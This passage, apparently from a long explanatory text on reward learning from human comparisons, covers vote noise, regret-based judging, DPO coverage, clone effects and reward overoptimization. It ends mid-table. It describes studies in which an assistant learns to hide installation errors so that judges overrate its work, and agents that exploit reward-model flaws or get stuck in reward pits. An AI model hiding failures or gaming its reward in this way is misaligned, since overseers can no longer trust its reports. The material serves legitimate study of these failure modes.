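Doubling the value of both accuracy and readability doesn't change the ratio. If accuracy were worth 12 and readability 8, the accurate answer would be better by 4 instead of 2, but it would still get 55% of the votes.

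Shubatt and Yang tested the model with choices between phone plans that had up to four kinds of charges. Participants chose for an imaginary customer whose data use they knew, so one plan was always cheaper. The researchers collected an average of 37 choices on each of 662 problems, and participants could earn a bonus based on the money they saved. People who faced the same problem twice changed their answer about 5% of the time when the ratio was close to 1, and more than four times as often when it was lowest.

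The fitted error rate fell from 32% at a ratio of 0 to 6% at a ratio of 1. At a given ratio, the amount of money at stake had almost no effect on errors. This is strong evidence against using votes to measure importance, because the researchers knew the true value of every option.

The same pattern appeared in choices between payments at different dates and in a dataset of over a million choices on nearly 10,000 lottery problems. In the lottery data, people reversed themselves in almost 30% of the hardest cases and 16% of the easiest. For phone plans, though, the model explained only slightly more of the variation than relative thinking, in which an attribute gets less weight when its values span a wider range. Combining the two explained more than either did alone, so difficulty is probably not the only reason votes vary.

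Important differences between chatbots' answers can be hard to see, although the experiments above didn't test such answers and a paragraph of text has no agreed list of attributes. In *Style Over Substance* (2023), crowdworkers gave similar ratings to models whose answers contained different amounts of factual error, which suggests that they weren't checking facts consistently. GPT-4 noticed some errors, yet it rated answers with several minor errors at 1206 and short correct answers at 1096. On this chess-style scale, the answers with errors would be expected to win about 65% of comparisons with the short correct ones.

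In Shubatt and Yang's model, difficulty makes choices between two options noisy but not biased, so a majority vote still identifies the better answer to each prompt if enough people vote. The vote is misleading only as a measure of how much better that answer is.

### Context effects in prices

Prices measure importance directly, but arbitrary numbers can influence them, as the experiments with social security numbers showed. This does no harm here if the number raises all of a judge's prices in the same proportion, as roughly happened in the experiments with unpleasant noises, because dividing by the judge's standard deviation removes the effect.

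Dividing by the standard deviation can also remove real information. If one judge sees medical questions and another sees requests to write toasts, the first may state much larger amounts for good reason. After the adjustment, both judges' amounts have the same spread.

Shubatt and Yang describe a distortion that no rescaling would correct. When people find something hard to compare with money, the price they choose moves towards the middle of the prices on offer. For example, a 19% chance of $23.50 and a 94% chance of $4.75 are both worth about $4.47 on average. The riskier lottery is hard to compare with a certain payment, and its possible prices range from $0 to $23.50, so the prices people choose for it move upwards. The safer lottery is close to a certain payment, so people price it more accurately.

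In an experiment with 151 people, most chose lotteries like the safe one when they compared the two kinds directly, but they put higher prices on the risky ones. Other participants named the chance of winning $24 that would be as good as each lottery, and by that measure the safe lotteries were worth more. A similar experiment with 152 people used payments such as $8.25 in 30 days and $27 in 750 days. People usually chose the earlier payment, but they valued the later one more highly when they stated its value as an amount of money today. When they stated values as waiting times for a fixed sum, the earlier payment was again worth more.

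The unit can therefore determine which of two options appears more valuable. Whitfill and Slocum's judges typed amounts into a box and saw no list of prices, so it is unclear how strongly the unit would affect their answers. A judge who doesn't know what a medical correction is worth may enter a typical amount, which would undervalue the most important improvements. The experiment with three prompts is somewhat reassuring, because choosing by price usually selected the model that the same judges preferred overall.

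Even a few prices may also be useful. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting method that combines rankings with a few judgments of size and keeps the loss below a fixed factor, however many strategies there are. For m strategies, the number of these judgments it needs is proportional to the square of the logarithm of m. For example, judges could flag especially bad answers.

*ResponseRank* infers how strongly judges prefer an answer from how long they take to choose, on the assumption that they decide faster when one answer is much better. It compares times only within similar groups, such as choices by the same person, because some people are slower than others. But in Shubatt and Yang's data, people took about 43% less time on the easiest phone plans than on the hardest, and the money at stake again made almost no difference. So a fast choice may show only that the choice was easy.

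A developer could also ask which improvement matters more, the right date or the graceful toast. The answer would settle the example even though it is only a single ordinal choice, because the theorem only rules out relying on comparisons within each prompt. Choosing is much harder when the models differ on thousands of prompts. Whitfill and Slocum note that a judge might need weeks to decide between GPT-4o and Grok 3. Such choices are also among the hardest by Shubatt and Yang's measure, since each model has many advantages that offset the other's. The developer would therefore need many judges to get a reliable majority.

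## Judging short clips of behaviour to set a long-run goal

An AI system that plays a game or controls a robot is hard to judge for the same reason that a whole language model is. It has to do well over thousands of steps, and few people would watch that many to make one comparison. Researchers therefore show judges short clips.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents using clips one or two seconds long. Contractors read a sentence or two about a task, watched two clips and picked the better one, usually within five seconds. The researchers used these choices to fit a reward function that scores each step of behaviour. They added up the scores within each clip and used the totals in the Bradley–Terry formula.

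Meanwhile, the agent trained on the current reward function, and its new behaviour supplied new clips for the judges. With 700 comparisons, the robots did nearly as well on eight standard tasks as robots trained on the true reward. Results on Atari, with 5,500 comparisons per game, were more mixed. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips in under an hour, using 900 comparisons they made themselves. OpenAI's post about the work, *Learning from human preferences*, describes a backflip as simple to judge but hard to specify.

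The backflip result is good evidence that brief judgments can be combined into a useful goal. But nearly all of a backflip fits into one clip. In chess, a player may win because of a move made forty moves earlier, which a short clip of the end of the game would not show.

### Partial return and regret

Adding up the scores within a clip assumes that judges ignore what comes before and after it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call this total the partial return and doubt that people judge by it. In one of their examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall it has not yet hit, and another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The scrape lowers the second clip's score, so the first has the higher partial return, but most people would probably prefer the second.

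Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. Let V(s) be the total reward an agent can still collect from situation s if it acts as well as possible from then on. For a clip that starts in situation s and ends in situation e, where chance plays no part,

partial return = the sum of the rewards within the clip

regret = V(s) − (partial return + V(e)).

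Regret is zero if every action in the clip was the best available, and positive otherwise. When outcomes depend partly on chance, Knox and colleagues compare V before each action with the total reward that the action leads to on average, and add up the differences. The best available action therefore adds no regret, even if it happens to turn out badly. In both models the choice probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry curve, with judges tending to favour the clip with higher partial return in one model and lower regret in the other.

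Suppose a delivery van loses one point for every step, and its job ends when it reaches a destination three steps away. One clip shows it driving two steps towards the destination, and another shows it driving two steps away. Both have a partial return of −2, so judges who go by partial return split evenly. V is −3 at the start. It is −1 at the end of the first clip and −5 at the end of the second, so the regrets are

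−3 − (−2 − 1) = 0 and −3 − (−2 − 5) = 4.

Judges who go by regret choose the van that drives towards the destination 98% of the time.

Now suppose the van gains a point for every step. Both clips have a partial return of 2, so judges who go by partial return again split evenly. The same holds for any two clips of equal length that stop short of the destination. The two reward functions therefore produce identical comparisons, but under one the van should drive straight to the destination, and under the other it should never arrive. Unlimited data of this kind would not be enough to determine which reward function is right, even if judges made errors exactly as Bradley–Terry describes.

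Knox and colleagues say this problem arose dramatically in their experiments. It disappears if every run has the same length, because an extra point per step then adds the same amount to every total. Christiano and colleagues had removed early endings from their tasks, such as stopping a run when a robot falls over, because these would have given the agent hints about the goal.

In another of Knox and colleagues' problems, an agent can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with an even chance of losing 10 points or winning 11. Error-free judges who go by partial return would rank the winning clip first, the safe one second and the losing one last, and they would give the same order if the prize were 9. But the gamble gains half a point on average with a prize of 11 and loses half a point with a prize of 9, so the order doesn't show whether the agent should gamble, just as George's ranking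 of A, B and C didn't settle the coin toss. In principle, how often judges made Bradley–Terry errors would reveal the size of the prize, but such errors would be very rare with gaps this large.

Judges who go by regret would solve the problem by ignoring luck. If the prize is 11, they prefer both gambling clips, including the one that loses 10 points, to the safe clip. If it is 9, they prefer the safe clip to both. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind, covering every pair of clips of a given length, always identify the best policies. The proof makes the demanding assumption that judges know what the best action would have been.

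### What people did in a delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested the two accounts on workers hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers learned a game in which a van drives around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50, and either event ended the game. Each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the road surface, while coins added $1 and roadblocks subtracted $1. After practising, each worker compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers discarded data from workers who did badly on a test of the rules or preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one, which left 1,812 judgments from 50 people.

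Since the researchers knew the true rewards, they could compute each clip's partial return and regret and check which predicted the choices better. Regret did, though both predicted individual choices poorly. The average loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, compared with 0.69 for guessing. At these losses, the typical probability (a geometric mean) assigned to the actual choice was about 57% for regret and 54% for partial return.

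The researchers then used the judgments to learn reward functions. Both methods led to nearly perfect driving with large training sets, but the regret method did so more often with small ones. If anything, the comparison favoured partial return, because the researchers had collected some of the pairs solely to help it. Without those pairs, partial return led to worse driving than choosing moves at random.

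The experiment shows that people consider what could happen after the clip ends. It is weaker evidence that they judge the quality of decisions, because nothing in this game depended on chance. Without chance, ranking clips by regret is the same as ranking them by how much they improved the van's prospects, including the money made or lost during the clip.

### Teaching people how to judge

If people don't judge the way an algorithm assumes, developers can change the algorithm or try to change how people judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people judge in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using the same kind of game. They displayed each clip's partial return or regret on the screen, trained people to calculate one of them, or reworded the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage partial return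 they asked which path had better immediate outcomes, and to encourage regret they asked which reflected better decision-making. The table shows how choices shifted relative to a control group's.

| Intervention | People per group | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | 39–43 | Significant shift | Significant shift |
| Training in the same game | 10 | Significant shift | Significant shift |
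| Training, then judging a different game | 10 | Significant shift | No shift |
| Rewording the question | 9 | Small but significant shift | No significant shift |

The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired people out. They also reworded the question in a version of the game with random tunnels. Asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to draw attention to the van's prospects, but the significant shift was towards judging decisions. The groups were small, so the results are a rough guide to the effect of each wording.

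Most of the interventions also led to better learned reward functions. The exception was training people to use partial return in the same game. Their choices fitted the assumed model much better than the control group's, but the reward functions learned from them were worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to partial return's problems with identification, meaning that choices can follow the model closely and still lack the information needed to learn the reward function.

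Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues maintain that such interventions change only how people express a preference, not the underlying reward function. That is reasonable in their experiments, where they had taught participants the dollar values beforehand and could check the results against them. It is harder to defend when nobody has written the values down. Two people with the same values will disagree about a winning lottery ticket if one is asked about immediate outcomes and the other about good decisions, and someone has to decide which answer the system should learn from.

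People may also have no settled view before they are asked. In one case, an earlier question changed how much noise people would accept to avoid drinking a mix of vinegar and Gatorade. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues themselves cite studies in which judges changed their answers because they knew a system would learn from those answers. One of their suggestions is to collect comparisons by both outcome and regret. For a lottery, comparisons by outcome show that winning is better than losing, and comparisons by regret show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

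### Judges' beliefs about what comes next

Judging by regret requires knowledge of how the world works, and judges can be wrong about that. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a robot looking for treasure on a grid, where each step costs a point. One clip shows it taking one step to the left edge, and another shows two steps towards the treasure. A judge who believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, may prefer the first clip. If the learner knows that the grid doesn't wrap around and assumes that the judge knows this too, it will conclude that something valuable is at the left edge.

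Marklund and Van Roy propose a third account, in which people judge by

bootstrapped return = partial return + the judge's own estimate of V(e).

The judge's estimate of the future may be wrong, so the learner fits a reward function and a separate function for the judge's expectations, then trains the agent on the reward function alone. Marklund and Van Roy prove that this recovers the judge's goals if some reward function represents those goals and the judge prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following from it. The method also works for people who judge by partial return, since their estimate of the future is zero everywhere.

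They tested it with two simulated judges who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 25-square grid. One judge wrongly believed that the robot could pass through the outer walls. The method recovered the same reward function from both, but it took about 15,000 comparisons to reach a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a lot for 25 squares, though they had made the task harder by leaving out pairs of clips that ended on the same square. Learning is faster with such pairs because the judge's expectations cancel out.

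*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) examines what happens if people look ahead and the learner assumes they don't. The result can be harmful, even though the agent earns points for making progress. The paper's example has three situations, which we can picture as the foot of a ladder, the ladder, and a treasure. At each step at the foot, the agent has a 1 in 15 chance of getting onto the ladder. It loses a point for each step it spends on the ladder. From there it can move on to the treasure, which is worth 20 points, and then it has to go back to the foot and wait again. The best policy is always to move on to the treasure. A full round then takes 17 steps on average and earns 19 points, or about 1.1 per step.

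Judges who compare single steps prefer the agent on the ladder to the agent still waiting, because the treasure is now close. Marklund and colleagues prove that a learner that treats these choices as comparisons of partial return ends up using V as the reward. Here V is 0 at the foot, 16.8 on the ladder and 18.9 at the treasure. An agent that stands on the ladder forever collects 16.8 per step, while one that keeps fetching the treasure collects 16.8 + 18.9 in 17 steps, or 2.1 per step. So the agent stays on the ladder, where it actually loses a point at every step, the worst possible result.

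A much smaller error would also keep the agent on the ladder. If the learner scored the foot and the treasure correctly, any score above 1.25 for the ladder would be enough. Rewarding each increase in V instead of V itself would prevent this, because an agent standing still would earn no reward.

Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever an agent can rarely repeat the outcome people want but can stay at an earlier stage. They imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Therapists often ask such patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, and later for longer. If the learned reward favours these first successes, and a cured patient stops coming, the AI therapist scores best by repeating the first exercise indefinitely. The theorem covers only the three-situation example, so it is still an open question how common this problem is in practice.

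*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined clip comparisons with recordings of an expert player. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to use a ladder on the way to a key, the agent got stuck on the top rung. The researchers had told their contractors to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but the contractors still preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. This created "reward pits", where the agent repeated useless movements. Other causes contributed in this game, including its high sensitivity to mistaken judgments.

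Rewarding progress can also help. In the driving game *Enduro*, overtaking is hard to learn by trial and error, and Christiano and colleagues' judges tended to reward any progress towards passing other cars. The resulting agent did better than one trained by the same algorithm on the game's real score. Judges can also correct some bad habits if they keep comparing clips while the agent trains. Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent exploitation of errors in the reward function only when they stopped collecting comparisons and trained a new agent on the finished function.

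### Judges who see only a log

The judges of Atari clips could at least see everything that happened on the screen, while people who rate an AI assistant often see less. A user who gives ChatGPT a thumbs-up has read the answer but not the web pages behind it, and doesn't yet know how the advice will turn out.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts from a favourable result proved by Skalse and colleagues. Judges see complete sequences of events and compare their total rewards, making errors that follow the Bradley–Terry model. Unlimited comparisons of all possible pairs then determine the total reward of every sequence, up to a shared constant. This is enough to identify the best policy, even if the reward for each step remains uncertain.

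The guarantee can fail when judges see only part of what happened. In Lang and colleagues' main example, an assistant installs software, and the judge sees only a log. The assistant can skip a difficult package, install it normally, or install it with a command that discards error messages. Suppose half of all installation attempts fail, a working installation is worth 10, and skipping the package is worth 0. A failure is worth −4 if the user sees the error and −6 if they don't, because they can't fix a problem they don't know about. Installing normally is then worth 3 on average, and hiding errors is worth 2.

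If the log doesn't mention the package, the judge has to guess whether the assistant skipped it or hid a failure. Suppose the judge puts the chance of a hidden failure at 20%. They value that log at 0.2 × (−6) = −1.2, and a log with an error message at −4. When they compare two failed installations, they prefer the one with the hidden error 94% of the time.

A reward model fitted to such choices assigns hidden failures a reward of −1.2. Hiding errors then appears to be worth 4.4 on average, while installing normally still appears to be worth 3, so the assistant learns to hide errors. To prevent this, the judge would have to suspect that more than two-thirds of silent logs conceal a failure. A judge who knew exactly how the assistant behaved, and reasoned perfectly, would not be fooled, because once the assistant hides every error, every silent log comes from a failure. But nobody knows a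 model's behaviour that well.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the assistant looks better to the judge by making them overestimate its work more. Too much suspicion causes the opposite problem, overjustification, in which the assistant gives up real value to avoid being underestimated. Suppose another package installs silently when it succeeds, and a successful install is worth 10. A detailed log would prove the success, but having to read it lowers that value to 8. A judge who believes that a silent log means success with probability p values it at 10p. If p is below 80%, the assistant learns to produce the detailed log every time.

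They prove that if what the judge sees is fully determined by what happened, and training produces a policy that looks best but isn't, that policy must show at least one of these faults compared with a truly best policy that training would have rejected. The result also covers direct preference optimization. It makes the generous assumption that judges weigh their beliefs consistently.

Developers could sometimes correct for the missing information if they knew what judges believe when they see each log. In four simulated cases, the standard method never found the best policy, and a method given the judge's beliefs found it in three, once by luck. The correction can fail because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant switched off error messages. From comparisons of logs, developers can learn only the average value of these two kinds of success, weighted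 by how likely the judge thinks each one is. A reward function that puts a very high value on successes with error messages switched off can therefore fit every comparison, and an assistant trained on it would go on hiding errors.

In the example with the long log, the comparisons determine the total rewards once the judge's beliefs are known. Lang and colleagues show that small mistakes about those beliefs cause only small mistakes in the result. Finding out what real judges believe about thousands of lines of output is much harder. One alternative they mention is to inspect some cases completely and use quick judgments for the rest.

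## Training on comparisons that cover only some answers

Developers have no judgments of most of the answers a language model could write, but training still determines how often the model will give those answers. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) used a small simulation to study what happens to them.

They created 500 possible answers and gave each a random score between −10 and 10. They drew 10,000 pairs from only the first 250 answers, so each of those appeared in about 80 pairs. They picked the winners by the Bradley–Terry formula and trained a model on the results with direct preference optimization (DPO).

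During training, the average probability of the 250 answers left out of the comparisons rose, though nothing in the data justified the increase. The scores were random, so these answers scored about zero on average, while the best of the compared answers scored close to 10.

DPO's training loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers in a pair. Suppose a model starts by giving answer A 45% of the time, B 45% and C 10%. People compare only A and B, and choose A 73% of the time. With β = 1, the model fits these choices perfectly if A becomes 2.7 times as likely as B. It could give A 66%, B 24% and C 10%, or A 7.3%, B 2.7% and C 90%. Both have the same loss, so the comparisons don't determine how often the model gives C.

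### Answers with shared features

In a second version of the experiment, Song and colleagues described each of 100 answers by 16 numbers, or features, and made its score a weighted sum of them. They again drew 10,000 pairs, but only from the first 50 answers, which did not include the best one. Both DPO and RLHF still made the best answer more likely, while answers that had won comparisons became less likely.

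Suppose B's features lie exactly halfway between those of A and C, and people's choices show that B scores one point higher than A. If the score is a weighted sum of the features, C must score one point higher than B. In the same way, the first 50 answers in the experiment varied enough to determine all 16 weights, which in turn determine the score of every other answer.

In the first version of the experiment, each answer's score was independent of the others, so no method could have found the best of the remaining 250. The second version assumes that one set of weights applies to all answers, which was true because Song and colleagues built the scores that way. The same kind of assumption, a straight line, failed for the doses of medicine.

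Language models are somewhere in between. A judgment about one answer usually applies to a close paraphrase of it, but it is unclear how much further it extends. Researchers have noticed that DPO often lowers the probability of both the winning and the losing answers in its data. The compared answers lost probability in both experiments, but it went to the best answer in one and to answers of unknown value in the other, so this drop alone doesn't show whether training is going well.

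### Two coverage conditions

DPO and RLHF have the same KL-penalized objective in theory, but Song and colleagues prove that the two methods need different coverage. They assume that the starting model wrote the answers in the data. Global coverage then means that some number C satisfies

(probability of an answer under the new model) / (its probability under the starting model) ≤ C

for every prompt, every answer and every possible new model. Some possible model gives any particular answer every time, so the starting model must give each answer a probability of at least 1/C. If there are 10^450 possible answers, the least likely one has a probability of at most 1 in 10^450, and C is at least 10^450. A guarantee that grows with C is then worthless.

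Local coverage requires the same inequality only for new models whose KL divergence from the starting model is below some limit, so C can be much smaller.

The proof for both methods assumes that the learned scores have an average squared error of ε on the starting model's answers. If a new model gives no answer more than C times as often as the starting model does, the average squared error on its answers is at most C × ε. The proof compares pairs of answers, one from the ideal model and one from the trained model, so the error bound is multiplied by C twice. Taking the square root shows that the trained model falls short of the ideal by at most an amount proportional to C × √ε.

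RLHF needs only local coverage because its training keeps the model near its starting point. If the reward model's scores always lie between −R and R, which developers can ensure by clipping them, the trained model's average score can be at most 2R higher than the starting model's. The trained model must also do at least as well on the training objective as the starting model, whose penalty is zero, so its own penalty can't exceed 2R. That penalty is β times the trained model's KL divergence from the starting model, so the divergence is at most 2R/β. To apply the penalty, developers have to sample new answers from the model as it changes, but nobody has to judge them.

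DPO has no such limit. Suppose the starting model gives only A and B, never C, and β is 1. DPO's implied scores for A and B could both be 0.1 too low. Their average squared error is only 0.01, and the gap between them is exactly right, so the error doesn't show up in the comparisons. But lowering both scores by 0.1 reduces the combined probability of A and B to 90.5%, which leaves 9.5% for C. The KL divergence is then infinite, because the starting model gives C zero probability. DPO applies its penalty only through the answers in the data, so nothing in training corrects this.

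An infinite divergence is an extreme case, since real language models give almost every answer some tiny probability. The guarantee for RLHF also has a weakness, because a model whose KL divergence from the starting model is below 2 can still devote 10% of its output to an answer that the starting model gave once in five billion times. The penalty alone therefore doesn't ensure local coverage with a reasonably small C, which has to be assumed separately.

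Song and colleagues tested their explanation by adding to DPO a penalty computed on fresh answers from the model. In a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the penalty raised the win rate judged by GPT-4 from 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered the KL divergence from 69 to 49. The model still did worse than full RLHF, so coverage probably explains only part of the difference. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may also generalize better.

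### When scores depend on the choice of pairs

Even comparing every pair of answers many times is not always enough. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, comparing some pairs more often than others affects only the precision of the scores. But *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the model is wrong about even one pair, the scores themselves depend on how often each answer appears in the data.

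Their proof starts from the fact that the best-fitting scores correctly predict each answer's average win rate against the other answers in the data. The predictions for individual pairs can still be wrong if the errors cancel out. If developers then include one of the mispredicted opponents more often, the errors no longer cancel, and the scores have to change, even with unlimited data.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that adding a duplicate answer can change which answer scores highest. In its example, 40% of people rank the answers a, b, c from best to worst, 30% rank them c, a, b, and 30% rank them b, c, a. Each group's errors follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, but the combined votes form a cycle that no single set of scores can reproduce. The table shows how often each answer wins, and its average win rate with and without a second copy of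 c in the data. An answer counts as winning half its comparisons with itself.

| | Against a | Against b | Against c | Average | Average with two copies of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 64% | 45% | 53% | 51% |
| b | 36% | 50% | 64% | 50% | 53% |
| c | 55% | 36% | 50% | 47% | 48% |

The fitted scores rank the answers by average win rate. Without the copy, *a* comes first. But *b* usually beats the copy and *a* usually loses to it, so adding the copy moves *b* ahead of *a*. This happens even though nobody has changed their mind and the copy adds no information about what people want.

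Xu and colleagues found that near-identical answers distort scores when people choose from three or more at a time. Here the same distortion occurs with pairs, because the groups have different tastes. Procaccia and colleagues also demonstrated the problem with descriptions of Paris that GPT-4o-mini wrote. The same model played three kinds of judges, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The reward model scored descriptions of romance highest at first, but scored descriptions of art highest after the researchers added near-copies to the data. They designed this case to show the problem, so it is little evidence of how common the problem is.

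They propose giving each answer less weight the more it resembles others in the data. In the example, c and its copy would each count half, and a would stay first. They prove that with this weighting, adding a close enough copy barely changes the scores if people value similar answers similarly. The method needs a measure of similarity between answers, and the proof assumes many comparisons of every pair, which real datasets lack.

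The guarantee is relative to the scores that the same method would have produced without the copy. It doesn't ensure that those scores match people's average values, and Procaccia and colleagues prove that no method can. Suppose two-thirds of votes favour b over a. Everyone might think b is better by 0.69, or half of people might think b is better by 4.6 while the other half think a is better by 0.65. Both cases would produce the same split of votes, but b's average lead would be 0.69 in the first and almost 2 in the second.

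Munos and colleagues replace single scores with a preference model that takes two answers and predicts how often people choose the first. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, its predictions for pairs in the data don't depend on how often each pair appears. They then train the language model towards a Nash equilibrium, a way of answering that no alternative beats more than half the time. In the example with three answers, the equilibrium gives a and c about 42.5% of the time each and b 15%. Adding a copy of c would only split c's share between the two.

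In a summarization experiment, one version of this method beat an RLHF model in 60% of comparisons, with PaLM 2 as the judge. Munos and colleagues don't consider this a fair comparison, because the two methods relied on different trained models of human preferences. A preference model also has the original coverage problem, since it still has to extrapolate to answers nobody compared.

### Choosing cautiously

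Developers who can't collect more comparisons can at least consider every reward function that fits the comparisons they have. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose making the choice that minimizes the largest loss across these functions. They also compute that loss, so developers know how bad the result could be.

They illustrate this with a simulated person who values three kinds of objects on a road. The task is to estimate how much more she values a driver who always steers right than one who always steers left. The true difference is 0.39. After one demonstration and five comparisons, the difference could still have been anything from −0.62 to 1.02, so the data didn't show which driver she preferred. The cautious estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which can't be wrong by more than 0.82. A method that picked any reward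 function that fit the data could have been wrong by 1.64.

This approach doesn't always keep an optimizer close to the data. Suppose we know that people's utility for a dose of medicine is either u, which rises until a dose of 10, or v, which peaks at 3 and then falls. The dose that minimizes the largest possible shortfall from the best dose is 6.5, which is 3.5 points worse than the best dose under either function. But if v is correct, a dose of 6.5 has a value of −0.5, which is worse than no medicine. If we instead choose the dose with the highest value in the worst case, we get 3.

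Both rules also depend on which utility functions we consider. If utility at doses beyond 3 could be anything, every dose has an unlimited possible loss under the first rule, because some untried dose might be better by any amount. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that the smallest possible loss may still be too large to accept. Their algorithm estimates how strongly a person prefers one given policy to another and doesn't search for the best policy.

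Pessimistic methods for language models follow the second rule. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) introduces one called PEPO. It divides the comparisons into several parts and trains a separate model on each with a cautious form of DPO. It then puts the models' probabilities on a common scale and bases each answer's probability on the lowest that any model gives it, so an answer that only one model favours stays unlikely.

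PEPO doesn't need the probability of each answer under the model that wrote it. Earlier pessimistic versions of DPO needed that probability or a good substitute. Developers often don't have these probabilities. For example, UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, includes answers from GPT-4, whose probabilities are not public.

Its guarantee is relative to any other model we choose as a benchmark. With N comparisons, PEPO falls short of the benchmark by at most an amount proportional to √(K/N), where K measures how well the data cover the benchmark. For a single prompt,

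K = the sum over all answers of (probability under the benchmark)² / (probability in the data).

In the experiment with 500 answers, each of the first 250 makes up 1/250 of the data. If the benchmark always gives the best of these, K is 250, so PEPO should come close to it with enough comparisons. K is infinite for a benchmark that always gives one of the other answers, so the guarantee gives no bound. DPO's guarantee uses the largest K of any possible model, so here it gives no bound even relative to the best compared answer.

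No cautious method can completely avoid this limit. Rawat cites a general result that no algorithm learning from fixed data can guarantee an improvement on the policy that produced the data if the data never include what the best policy does.

Barla and colleagues' theorem also assumes a finite list of prompts and answers, with nothing learned about one from another. The number of comparisons it requires grows with the square of the number of answers and exponentially with the range of their scores, so for language models it shows which factors matter but isn't a usable figure. In experiments on UltraFeedback, DPO's win rate against the initial model rose during the first few passes through the data and then dropped, while PEPO's levelled off. PEPO's best win rates were 76% with Llama and 87% with Mistral, compared with 71% and 83% for the better of two earlier pessimistic methods.

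These results are encouraging, but the separate models all start from the same language model, so they may make the same mistake about an answer that was in none of their training data. Taking the lowest probability wouldn't correct that mistake. PEPO is also slower to use than DPO because it runs several models to write each answer.

### Comparisons from the current model

Developers can also collect new comparisons as the model changes. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyse a simple version of this in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, where in each round the current model writes pairs of answers, a judge compares them, and DPO updates the model. If each round is large enough, the updated model is closer to the target, so it writes the relevant answers more often and the next round of comparisons is more informative.

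Cutting the error to a tenth can take 100 times as many comparisons if they all come from the starting model, but only a fixed number of extra rounds if each round collects fresh comparisons. Kim and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no method that uses only the starting model's answers can avoid the slower rate.

The target in this theorem is the best model under the KL penalty, and that model never gives an answer that the starting model would never give. The proof assumes that the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly and that scores are weighted sums of known features, as in Song and colleagues' second experiment. The first round must include enough comparisons to make up for the starting model's poor coverage. If the starting model gives the best answers once in a million times, developers need a huge number of comparisons before the rounds start to help.

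Kim and colleagues show that developers can remove this obstacle by choosing pairs deliberately. If developers know the features, they can select answers that differ in every relevant way before training starts, and two rounds are then enough. Like Alice's assumptions about Bob, known features reduce the number of options that people have to compare. However, nobody has a complete list of the features that matter in real answers.

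New comparisons are also expensive, so developers often use another AI model as the judge. Kim and colleagues note that repeated training on one AI judge's preferences can make the model overfit to them or degrade. New rounds then cover more of that judge's preferences, which may differ from people's.

New rounds can also change the goal if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. In Procaccia and colleagues' example, *a* usually beats *b*, *b* usually beats *c*, and *c* usually beats *a*. If the current model mostly writes *b*, the next reward model will score *a* highest. Once the model mostly writes *a*, the following reward model will score *c* highest, and the one after that will score *b* highest again. The model could keep cycling unless the penalty for moving away from the starting model is strong enough to stop it.

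## Optimizing a learned reward until true quality falls

Training a language model against a reward model usually improves its answers at first. If training continues long enough, the answers can get worse while their scores keep rising, which researchers call overoptimization. Measuring it requires judging the true quality of many thousands of answers, and human judges are too expensive for that.

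*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced human judges with a six-billion-parameter reward model, called the gold model. The gold model scored pairs of answers from a version of GPT-3, and the higher-scoring answer always won. The researchers trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized answers for a proxy model's score (the proxy reward) and checked the gold model's score for the same answers (the gold reward).

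Gold reward rose and then fell, while proxy reward kept rising. Larger proxy models and those trained on more comparisons did better. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance. Training on four times as many different comparisons helped, but going through the same comparisons four times didn't.

### Picking the best of n answers

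The simplest way to optimize for a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The language model writes n answers to a prompt, and the developers keep the one with the highest proxy reward. The model itself doesn't change, but the answers that survive differ from its usual ones. Their KL divergence from the starting model is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

In best-of-n sampling, an answer that outscores a fraction q of what the starting model writes wins if the other n − 1 candidates all score lower, which has probability q^(n − 1). The answer could be any of the n candidates, so best-of-n makes it n × q^(n − 1) times as likely as before. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio among winning answers. Since log q averages −1/n among winners, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.

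Picking the best of 10 answers gives a KL divergence of 1.4, the best of 1,000 gives 5.9, and the best of 60,000 gives 10. The table shows some answers that one small proxy model picked for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Candidates | Chosen answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
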